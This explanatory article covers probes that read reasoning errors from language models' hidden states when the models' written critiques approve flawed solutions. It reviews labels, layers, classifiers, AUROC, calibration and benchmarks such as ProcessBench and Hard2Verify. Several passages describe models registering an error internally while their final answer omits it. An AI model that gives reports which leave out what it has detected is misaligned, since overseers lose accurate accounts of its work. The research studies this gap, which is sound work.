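# Reasoning errors that language models register internally but do not report

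## What a probe is, and how often written critiques miss errors

Language models asked to critique a worked solution often approve it even when it contains a mistake. As a model processes the solution, it computes long lists of numbers, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those numbers, can sometimes flag the wrong step that the critique missed. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. These models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and most of the tests use mathematics.

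Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. A solution to a word problem about how many bandages remain simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59, since 100 − 16 = 84 and 84 − 25 = 59. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to critique the solution paragraph by paragraph. The model wrote that the step was correct, rewrote the expression as x + 69 − 25 = x + 44, and concluded that there was no error. The 69 should be 84. When the researchers added a fixed vector to its hidden states, the same model wrote a critique that identified the error. Zhou and colleagues found that critiques in other failures also repeated the solution's intermediate results instead of recalculating them. They publish no classifier score for the bandage step, so the example doesn't show whether the model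 registered the error internally.

### Hidden states and probes

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers (36 in Qwen3-8B), each of which updates every list based on the tokens before it. A hidden state is the list for one token after one layer, and is typically thousands of numbers long. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the end of the line with x + 44 can reflect the problem and the solution up to that point, but nothing after it.

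The full reasoning that a model writes in one attempt at a problem is a trace, and a step is one segment of it, usually a paragraph, that a reader can judge right or wrong. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts a label such as "this step is wrong". The commonest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

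score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here the h's are the numbers of the hidden state, the w's and b are what the probe learns, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run many labelled steps through the model, save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer for each, and fit the weights so that wrong steps score high and right steps low. They then test the probe on steps it has not seen. The model stays frozen, so whatever the probe picks up was already in the hidden state, though it may not be the error itself.

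In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, its own answers to trivia questions. They trained linear probes on the model's hidden state at the line break directly after each answer. At that token the model has not yet reached the instruction to check the answer, so anything the probes find there arose while the model processed only the question and the answer.

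The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. For example, a probe might give three wrong steps the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right steps 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong step with a right one, and the wrong step scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore eight out of nine, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For comparison, Gemma's stated confidence in its trivia answers predicted whether they were right with an AUROC of 0.74.

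AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.55, this probe catches two of the three wrong steps and raises no false alarms. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one correct step. If wrong steps are rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms even when its AUROC is 0.89.

The idea is older than the work on reasoning steps. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied whether language models can estimate the chance that their own answers are correct. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. At about the same time, Burns and colleagues looked for a truth signal in hidden states without using labels, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues probed the answers that models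 themselves produce. Kumaran and colleagues group the work of Azaria and Mitchell, Burns, and Orgad with other research showing that internal activations carry information about the quality of an output, often at odds with the confidence the model expresses. Most of that early work dealt with single statements and short answers. Traces are harder to judge because the error is somewhere in the middle and has to be located.

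### How often written critiques miss the error

Studies in this area often use two collections of labelled solutions. The older is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad level). For each solution, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step or certified that there was none. They counted miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors. In one solution, the model has to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets 28° instead of 152°. The annotators marked the step with the false identity.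 They did not label later steps, because a valid deduction from a false premise is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder set. The researchers had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition, and kept 200 of their solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling every step and marked 780 as wrong. They followed a stricter rule than ProcessBench, counting a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier error, even if its own logic holds.

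Zhou and colleagues ran both sets with the plain ProcessBench prompt, which asks for the index of the first faulty paragraph, or −1 if there is none. On ProcessBench the models answered without first writing a long chain of reasoning.

| Problems | Qwen3-1.7B accepts correct solutions | Qwen3-1.7B finds the faulty step | Qwen3-8B accepts correct solutions | Qwen3-8B finds the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
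| GSM8K | 96.4% | 17.9% | 96.4% | 54.6% |
| MATH | 84.2% | 14.5% | 83.0% | 58.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.8% | 7.7% | 76.1% | 54.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 82.6% | 8.0% | 73.4% | 53.8% |

Qwen3-8B failed on 94 of the 207 flawed solutions from GSM8K, whose problems are meant for schoolchildren. As the problems get harder, it locates about the same share of errors but rejects more of the correct solutions. On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B ran in "thinking mode", which lets it reason at length before answering. It accepted 94.0% of the correct solutions and found the faulty step in 12.8% of the flawed ones.

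A critique that names the wrong step gets no credit, and this happens often, so the 12.8% figure does not mean that the critique approved the other 87.2%. Pandit and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode with a prompt that asks for a yes or no on every step. Under that prompt, the model marked at least one step as wrong in 57.6% of flawed solutions. The first step it marked was the true first error in only about 17% of flawed solutions, a figure derived from the published accuracy and F1 scores. In about 40% of flawed solutions, therefore, the model objected but marked the wrong step as the first error. These failures are very different from approving a flawed solution, which matters when trying to show that a model failed to report an error.

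The miss rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, partly because prompts change how readily a model objects. When Pandit and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B directly for the first incorrect step, it found 22.8%, and its acceptance of correct solutions fell to 69.0%. Zhou and colleagues adapted that prompt and got 18.0%. The acceptance percentages on Hard2Verify are fairly coarse because they appear to be based on only 42 fully correct solutions.

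Stronger models find more errors but still miss many. GPT-5 found 62.7% of the first errors on Hard2Verify in 2025, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 25.9%. The 2026 scores are measured differently. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini flags around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify. This figure counts a step as flagged if any of eight runs flags it, which also increases false alarms, and it covers all wrong steps, including those that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a false accept rate of 9.7% and a false reject rate of 11.4%. Its checker turns the trace into a structured form and then tests it piece by piece, so it is hardly an ordinary written critique.

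Large proprietary models, not just small ones, approve bad proofs when the proofs look plausible. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with experts' on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%. When rejections counted only if they gave a sound reason and located the error, the rejection rates fell to 35.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55.1% for GPT-5.5. These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller checking model's verdicts varied between runs.

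### Four claims in one

The claim that a model registered an error internally but did not report it has four parts: the step is wrong, the hidden state distinguishes it from correct steps, the model's written judgement misses it, and the probe detects more than the text's wording or the problem's difficulty. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true, so each needs its own test.

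Even the label marking a step as wrong can be uncertain. ProcessBench required three annotators to agree and used up to five per solution, yet it still discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed immediately on only 47.8% of the flawed ones, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. Experts also disagree about where an argument first goes wrong, and Zheng and colleagues warn that labels on the olympiad problems may contain mistakes, so a critique that points one step away from the label may be correct.

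What a probe on the hidden state can detect depends on the label it was trained to predict. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.986 for a probe that predicts whether Gemma will go on to call its answer correct. That high score does not make the probe a good error detector, because Gemma endorses 68% of its own wrong answers and the probe will reproduce those mistakes. To detect errors that a model endorses, a probe has to be trained on labels of actual correctness.

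A model may miss an error in one written critique and report it in another. To build their steering vector, Zhou and colleagues generated 16 critiques for each flawed solution and kept the solutions for which at least one critique found no error and at least one named the right step. There were enough of these solutions to build the vector. With only one critique per solution, a researcher could easily count an error as unreported when the same model would have reported it on a second try.

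The probe may still have found a shortcut. Harder problems produce more flawed solutions. In ProcessBench, for example, 76% of the Omni-MATH solutions contain an error, against 52% of those from GSM8K. A probe that had learned only to tell olympiad problems from school problems would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.62 for detecting errors on those two subsets combined. Length is another cue, since flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4. A classifier that sees only the written text can pick up both cues, so researchers usually compare the probe with one. If the probe does no better, the result is evidence only that flawed solutions can be recognized from their text, without access to the model's internals.

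## Building a probe that reads correctness from hidden states

Researchers building a probe must choose the label it predicts, the hidden state it takes as input, the type of classifier, and how to split the data for training and testing. The label matters most because it determines what a high score can mean.

### The label

The easiest label to produce is whether the trace ends in the right answer. A script compares the final answer with a reference, and every hidden state from that trace gets the same label. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) labelled traces this way in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, as did Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) for their LiLaVe probe in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. The label doesn't show where the error occurred, so the correct opening steps of a failed trace are labelled wrong along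 with the faulty one. It also misses errors in traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which Piotrowski and colleagues consider rare. The script can also misgrade answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that their script had rejected answers such as "true" where the reference was "yes", though correcting this changed their AUROC by at most 0.004.

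Reasoning models write long traces before they answer, and they often reach one answer, then go back and try another route. One trace can therefore contain several answers, and researchers can label each as correct or incorrect. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels answers this way.

Step validity is closer to what a written critique judges, but a person or another model has to assign it, and conventions differ. The prompts in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tell a judge model to sort flagged steps into four groups: new errors, sound steps that use an earlier wrong result, steps that merely restate a wrong result, and steps that are correct after all. Under Hard2Verify's stricter rule, which Barkallah and colleagues repeat in their baseline prompt, the first three groups count as wrong. Zhou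 and colleagues took the labels for their correctness probe from ActPRM, a set of 663,000 examples annotated by an automatic pipeline, so the pipeline's mistakes carry over to the probe.

Researchers can also inject an error into a correct trace, so they know exactly where it is. But the injection label doesn't show whether the model recovers from the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often recover from injected mistakes and give the right answer without writing anything about the mistake. Such a trace is faulty according to the injection label but correct according to a final-answer label.

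The most expensive label is the rollout rate. From a given point in the trace, the model writes K fresh continuations, and the rate is the share that reach the right answer:

rollout rate = (number of continuations with a correct answer) / K

Subhnil and colleagues used 8 continuations at about every second step, and 16 at some steps. Where the true chance of success is 0.1, the rate from 8 continuations varies by about 0.1 in either direction, so rates of 0 and 0.2 are hard to tell apart. A continuation that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument still counts as a success.

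A final-answer label amounts to a rollout rate computed from a single continuation, the one the model wrote. Subhnil and colleagues prove that a probe trained on final answers at every step would, with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, learn the average chance of success among all traces that give it the same input. That average equals a given trace's chance of success only if the hidden states keep everything in the text that bears on the outcome, which the researchers didn't test.

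The bandage step from the previous section, which gives x + 44 instead of x + 59, is treated differently under each label.

| Label | Value for the bandage step |
|---|---|
| Final answer | Wrong if the solution carries x + 44 to the end, right if a later line repairs it |
| Intermediate answer | None of its own, since x + 44 still contains an unknown; it takes the label of the next answer in the trace |
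| Step validity | Wrong, and the first error in the solution |
| Injected error | None, because the mistake came from the model that wrote the solution; a data set that marks only injected errors would list the step as clean |
| Rollout rate | A number from 0 to 1, depending on how many continuations repair the sum |

The labels differ even more for the steps after the mistake. Suppose the next line sets x + 44 equal to 94 and gets x = 50, where the answer should be 35. The subtraction is correct, so the line is valid on its own, but it is wrong under the Hard2Verify rule, and ProcessBench leaves it unlabelled. If 2 of 8 continuations from the faulty line redo the sum and reach 35, the rollout rate is 0.25, so the trace counts as recoverable even though it contains an undisputed mistake.

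Step validity is the natural label for testing whether a model registered an error and left it out of its critique, because the critique has to judge the same steps. Final-answer labels support a weaker claim, that something in the hidden state predicts failure. Many published results with high AUROC use final-answer labels, so they don't establish that a probe found any particular mistake.

### The layer and the token

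A probe needs only one or a few of the thousands of hidden states that a model computes for a trace. Piotrowski and colleagues compared the options in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They used five layers (the last, and the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th from the end) and 64 tokens (the first 32 and the last 32 of each solution). They trained a separate classifier for each pair of layer and token to predict whether the final answer was right, or 320 classifiers per data set. They did this for four sets of mathematics problems and a harder variant of one of them.

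The classifiers had the highest AUROC on the last tokens. No layer stood out, and even the 16th from the end, halfway up the model, worked well. The classifiers also did clearly better than guessing on the first few tokens of the solution, especially on MATH, even though the model had written too little for there to be an error to detect. Presumably the hidden state reflects how hard the problem is for the model. A probe on the last token has access to the same information, so some of its success may have nothing to do with mistakes in the solution.

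Piotrowski and colleagues chose the last 16 tokens and all five layers. Their classifier scores each of these 80 hidden states, and LiLaVe outputs the average score, which worked better than the minimum or the maximum. They trained a separate classifier for each data set on 1,000 problems with five solutions each, except for GSM-Symbolic, a set of rewritten GSM8K problems, where they reused the GSM8K classifier. They compared LiLaVe with the model's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, with the probability the model gave to the last tokens it wrote, and with a verifier, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on more than 250,000 examples to grade solutions.

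| Problems | LiLaVe | Stated confidence | Token probability | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two extra clauses | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

*AUROC for predicting whether Llama 3.1 8B's final answer is right.*

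A small classifier on the hidden states roughly matches a much larger verifier. But the table has no text baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the signal is also visible in the written solution.

Other studies also differ on the best layer. Yuan and colleagues write that the signal peaks at 70 to 85% of the way up the model, but the layers their own selection procedure picked include layer 16 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. It is safest to assume that the layer has to be chosen separately for each model and data set.

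For single steps, the choice of token matters more. A hidden state taken at the equals sign in the bandage step can't reflect the error, because the model has not yet processed x + 44. Researchers usually use the line break at the end of the step, since by then the model has processed the whole step. Zhou and colleagues used a paragraph break in the written critique, directly before the paragraph that assesses the step. They looked there for the model's tendency to accept or reject, and by that point the hidden state also reflects the earlier paragraphs of the critique. A researcher who wants to know what the model registered before it started to write a critique should use the line break in the solution.

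Another option is to average the probe's scores over a whole trace. Yuan and colleagues compared positions for Qwen2.5-3B on 89 test cases. Averaging the scores of all steps gave an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.800 for the last token of the trace, 0.787 for the first step and 0.754 for the last step. The ranking means little, because the 95% interval for the first step (0.634 to 0.840) covers all four values. Averaging also loses the location of the error, which a researcher needs to compare the probe with a critique of a specific step.

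It's easy to accidentally take the hidden state from the wrong position. In the experiments by Subhnil and colleagues, the position they used for the final step was in an earlier step for about half of the traces. They report this error but did not rerun the experiments. Printing the token at each chosen position for a few dozen traces would probably have caught it.

### The classifier

The linear probe from the previous section is what statisticians call logistic regression. Yuan and colleagues first standardize each number in the hidden state, subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, and then apply the same formula:

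p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In their set-up p is the probability that the trace is wrong. Training looks for the weights that minimize

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (1/2C) (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Here N is the number of training examples, and y is 1 for a wrong trace and 0 for a right one. The first term is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. The second term penalizes large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

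A toy hidden state with only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Say the raw values are 5 and −1, the training means are 3 and 1, and the standard deviations are 2 and 4. The standardized values are (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and (−1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. With weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and b = −0.3, the sum is

1.2 × 1 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) − 0.3 = 1.3

and σ(1.3) is about 0.79. The probe gives this trace a 79% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, it adds −log 0.79, or about 0.24, to the first part of the loss. If it is right, it adds −log 0.21, or about 1.54.

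The probe needs the penalty because hidden states are so long. Yuan and colleagues trained on 100 problems, and a linear classifier with thousands of weights can fit almost any labelling of 100 examples perfectly, even a random one. They set C to 0.1. Taken literally, their formula gives the toy weights a penalty of 10.4, which is much larger than the error term and would shrink the weights close to zero. Common software applies C to the summed error instead of the average, and with 100 examples the penalty on the same weights would be about 0.1. Anyone who rebuilds such a probe should check which version the code uses.

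Zhang and colleagues allowed for a larger classifier, a network with two layers of weights:

p = σ( ReLU(hW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂ )

The first set of weights, W₁, turns the hidden state into 16 or 32 new numbers. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ combines the results into a single score. In their setup, p is the probability that an answer is right, the opposite of Yuan and colleagues' convention.

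They also weighted the loss, since strong models get most answers right and a probe that always predicts "right" would look good:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ wα y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The weight w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and α is a setting that the researchers tune. For one of their models on MATH, 77% of the training answers were right, so w is 0.23/0.77, or 0.30. With α at 1, the right answers together count as much as the wrong ones.

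Whether to add the extra layer depends on what the probe is for. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state hold the result a step claims and the result it should have reached, but the model never compares them. Wrong steps might have the pairs (44, 59) and (59, 44), and right steps (44, 44) and (59, 59). A linear probe can't separate these. Its raw scores for the two wrong pairs always add up to the same total as its scores for the two right pairs, so the wrong pairs can't both score higher than the right ones. A network with just two ReLU units can separate them, since ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is 15 for both wrong pairs and 0 for both right ones. That network would detect errors very well, but it would be making the comparison itself, and the model would hold both numbers without having registered that they differ.

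For this reason, researchers who study models' internals prefer small probes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats accurate prediction by a low-capacity probe as evidence that the hidden state encodes the variable in an easily accessible form. If only a large probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in some form, but the probe may have computed the variable itself.

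A linear probe often performs about as well as more complex classifiers. For Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 for a linear probe, 0.944 for a small network and 0.893 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On GSM8K, however, Piotrowski and colleagues found that boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, consistently beat logistic regression and two kinds of network. The higher score was a good reason to use the trees because they wanted a practical verifier. Logistic regression would be better evidence of what the model itself has worked out, even with a lower score.

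Keeping a probe linear limits what it can compute, but it can still rely on cues unrelated to what it is meant to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a linear probe that used hidden states to classify tasks as deductive, inductive or abductive with 100% accuracy. Differences in how the three kinds of task were formatted explained the whole result.

### Splitting the data and checking calibration

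Hidden states from the same trace resemble each other, and traces for the same problem share its text and difficulty. If hidden states from one problem appear in both the training and test data, the probe can score well by recognizing the problem. Holding out whole problems prevents this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes for whether copying a hidden state into a run where the model answers directly makes that answer correct. It divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four.

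Subhnil and colleagues measured the effect of splitting by trace instead of by problem. They had about four traces per problem, and when they split at random by trace, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace. The AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed, from 0.814 to 0.817, so a good AUROC doesn't show that the split is clean. But the leak did affect their test of whether the probe missed one kind of failure more often than another. They had decided beforehand to count only a difference above 0.08. The difference was 0.085 with the leaky split and 0.037 with whole problems held out.

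Choosing the layer with the best test score tends to overstate how well a probe works. Suppose a model has 30 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance shifts each test result by about 0.05. If those errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.90. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it doesn't vanish. Yuan and colleagues chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on their 100 training problems, training on four fifths and testing on the remaining fifth in turn, and then tested the chosen probe on 200 other problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on the new problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.703 to 0.811. With only 100 training problems, cross-validation gives a rough estimate of how good the probe is, and the result on held-out problems is a better guide.

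A probe's score also depends on how the test solutions were generated. Researchers control the randomness of a model's word choice by setting the temperature, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely token. On GSM8K, the LiLaVe classifiers trained on solutions generated at temperature 1.1 reached an AUROC of 0.79 on solutions generated at 0 and 0.91 on solutions generated at 1.1. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the errors a model makes at high temperature are easier to spot. On linear equations, however, the scores mostly fell slightly as the temperature of the test solutions rose. AUROC figures are therefore only comparable if the test solutions were generated in the same way.

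A high AUROC doesn't show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance. That property is calibration, and the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between the average prediction and the actual share of positive cases, and then average the differences, weighted by the number of cases:

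ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × | average prediction − actual share |

Suppose a probe predicts whether each of 100 answers is right. Sixty predictions fall in a bin with an average predicted probability of 0.85, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average of 0.25, and 10 of those answers (25%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.25| = 0.06.

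Temperature scaling is a simple fix for poor calibration, unrelated to the temperature used to generate text. It divides the sum inside σ by a constant fitted on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the toy trace above would go from σ(1.3) = 0.79 to σ(0.65) = 0.66. The AUROC doesn't change because the cases stay in the same order.

Class weights can distort a probe's calibration. A probe that minimizes Zhang and colleagues' weighted loss gives odds that are wα times the true odds. With w = 0.30 and α = 2, an answer with a true 80% chance of being right would get a score of about 0.71. Their hyperparameter search selected an α of 2 or 3 for every model on GSM8K and MATH, where most answers were right, which cancels much of the weighting.

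A useless probe can also have a low ECE. If it gives every answer the same score, equal to the overall share of correct answers, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

### A worked case from April 2025

Zhang and colleagues carried out all of these stages on six open-weight reasoning models. Five were Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, and the sixth was the Qwen team's QwQ-32B. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the AIME high-school competition, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

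They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "verify" or one of three similar phrases, assuming that these mark a new approach. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer, if any, from each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbour that had one. The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the last token of each chunk. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, up to 1,000 training problems gave 6,259 chunks.

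To pick the classifier, the researchers tried 216 combinations of settings for every model and data set. They ranked the results by accuracy on validation data and took the smallest of the top ten. In 15 of the 24 cases that was a linear probe. Since the rule favours small classifiers, this shows only that a linear probe was among the ten best in those cases. The validation data seem to have been a random fifth of the chunks, so chunks from one trace could appear in both the training and validation data. The test problems were separate, so this overlap would not inflate the final scores.

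The paper reports AUROC values above 0.7 and ECE below 0.1 when training and test problems came from the same collection, but its tables include exceptions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of only 0.67 on KnowLogic, and six of the 24 ECE values are 0.10 or higher, with a maximum of 0.14. The paper also reports an AUROC above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, but that result rests on 104 chunks from 25 problems. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had an ECE of 0.03, yet with a cut-off of 0.5 it accepted 99% of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones.

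Zhang and colleagues also tested whether correctness is readable before the answer appears. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of each paragraph to predict whether the next answer would be right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, accuracy was 79% at the end of a chunk and 14 points lower a tenth of the way in. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 77% of that model's chunks end in a right answer, so always predicting "right" would score about as well. The AUROC also rose towards the end of the chunk, which is better evidence that the signal grows as the model approaches an answer. The signal present from the start may mostly reflect the problem's difficulty, as with the first tokens in the LiLaVe experiment.

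They trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which doesn't write long traces, and the probe did much worse. They suggest that training a model on long reasoning traces strengthens its ability to check itself. The comparison is uneven, though, because a model that writes one answer per problem yields at most 1,000 training examples, while its reasoning counterpart yielded 6,259 chunks. They also tested the probes on other collections of problems, with mixed results, and used them to stop reasoning early.

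Later work suggests that correctness is readable in ordinary instruction-tuned models as well as reasoning models. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.852 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. LiLaVe, which appeared in the same month as Zhang and colleagues' study, had already reached 0.88 on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B.

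Zhang and colleagues' lack of a text baseline now looks more serious. In October 2026 Subhnil and colleagues trained a much larger probe, with over 15 million parameters, on two Qwen3 reasoning models and hard mathematics problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written trace, such as how often it checks or backtracks and where the answer appears, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe beat the classifier by at least 0.05, and it did not. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features did raise the AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contributed something that those features missed. The researchers also found that a probe trained on rollout rates ranked two kinds of failure in the opposite order from one trained on final answers,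 though the two probes differed in more than their labels.

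## Recording what the model itself says about the error

How researchers ask a model for its own judgement of a case affects whether an error counts as unreported.

### Written judgements and output probabilities

| Method | What the model does | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Free written critique | Assesses the solution in its own words | The closing verdict and the reasons for it |
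| Yes/no verdict | Answers a question such as "Is this correct?" | One word or letter |
| First wrong step | Names the first faulty paragraph, or −1 for none | A number |
| Stated confidence | Rates how likely the answer is to be right | A percentage, or a phrase such as "highly likely" |
| P(True) | Answers whether the solution is true or false | The probability of the token "True", whatever the model writes |
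| Agreement | Solves the problem several times | The share of attempts with the same answer |

The critique, the verdict, the step number and the stated confidence are verbalized, because they appear in text that a user can read. P(True) is not verbalized, because it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token before writing one, and the text doesn't show them. Agreement is not verbalized either, because it can be found only by comparing several answers.

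Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 for three wrong answers, and 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for three right ones. If it always writes the more likely token, it writes "True" all six times, so its written verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But P(True) is lower for every wrong answer than for every right one, so its AUROC is 1. A probe with the same AUROC would therefore separate right from wrong answers better than the written verdicts do, but no better than the output probabilities.

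Yuan and colleagues compared several of these measures on 200 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-3B. Their probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five answers, 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for stated confidence. Measuring agreement requires generating five times as much text, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect agreement score. Agreement also scores only the final answer, so it can't show whether the model flagged a particular step.

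### Format, timing and authorship

On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B often objected to a flawed solution but misidentified the first wrong step. Such a response counts as a miss when the prompt asks for that step, but as a detection when the prompt asks only a yes/no question about whether the solution contains an error.

With reasoning models, researchers also have to decide which text to record, because the written reasoning and the final answer can disagree. *RPCBench* (2026) tested models on recommendation tasks with faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21%) from seven models, the reasoning mentioned the fault but the final answer did not. Researchers who recorded only the final answers would count these cases as unreported errors, although the model had written the objection down.

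The rating scale affects how useful a model's stated confidence is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Identical ratings can't rank the cases that share them, which pushes the AUROC towards 0.5. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model, as measured by a ratio that reaches 1 when the ratings use all the available information about which answers are right. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

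Rewording the request seems to matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.913 when researchers varied the confidence prompt, compared with 0.986 when they varied the answer prompt. But models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, and much of the probing research uses models of that size.

The effect of when a model is asked for its confidence is harder to assess. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its trivia answers once while answering and again in a separate prompt that showed the same answers. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so a single rating is a fairly noisy record of the model's confidence.

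They also tested whether Gemma works out its confidence only when asked for a rating or whether its hidden states already contain it once the answer is complete. They added a steering vector at the line break between the answer and the request for a rating. The vector was the average hidden state for 25 high-confidence answers minus the average for 25 low-confidence ones. The stated confidence rose, and it fell when they added the reverse vector. Steering at the next token had no effect. When they replaced the line-break state of a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same.

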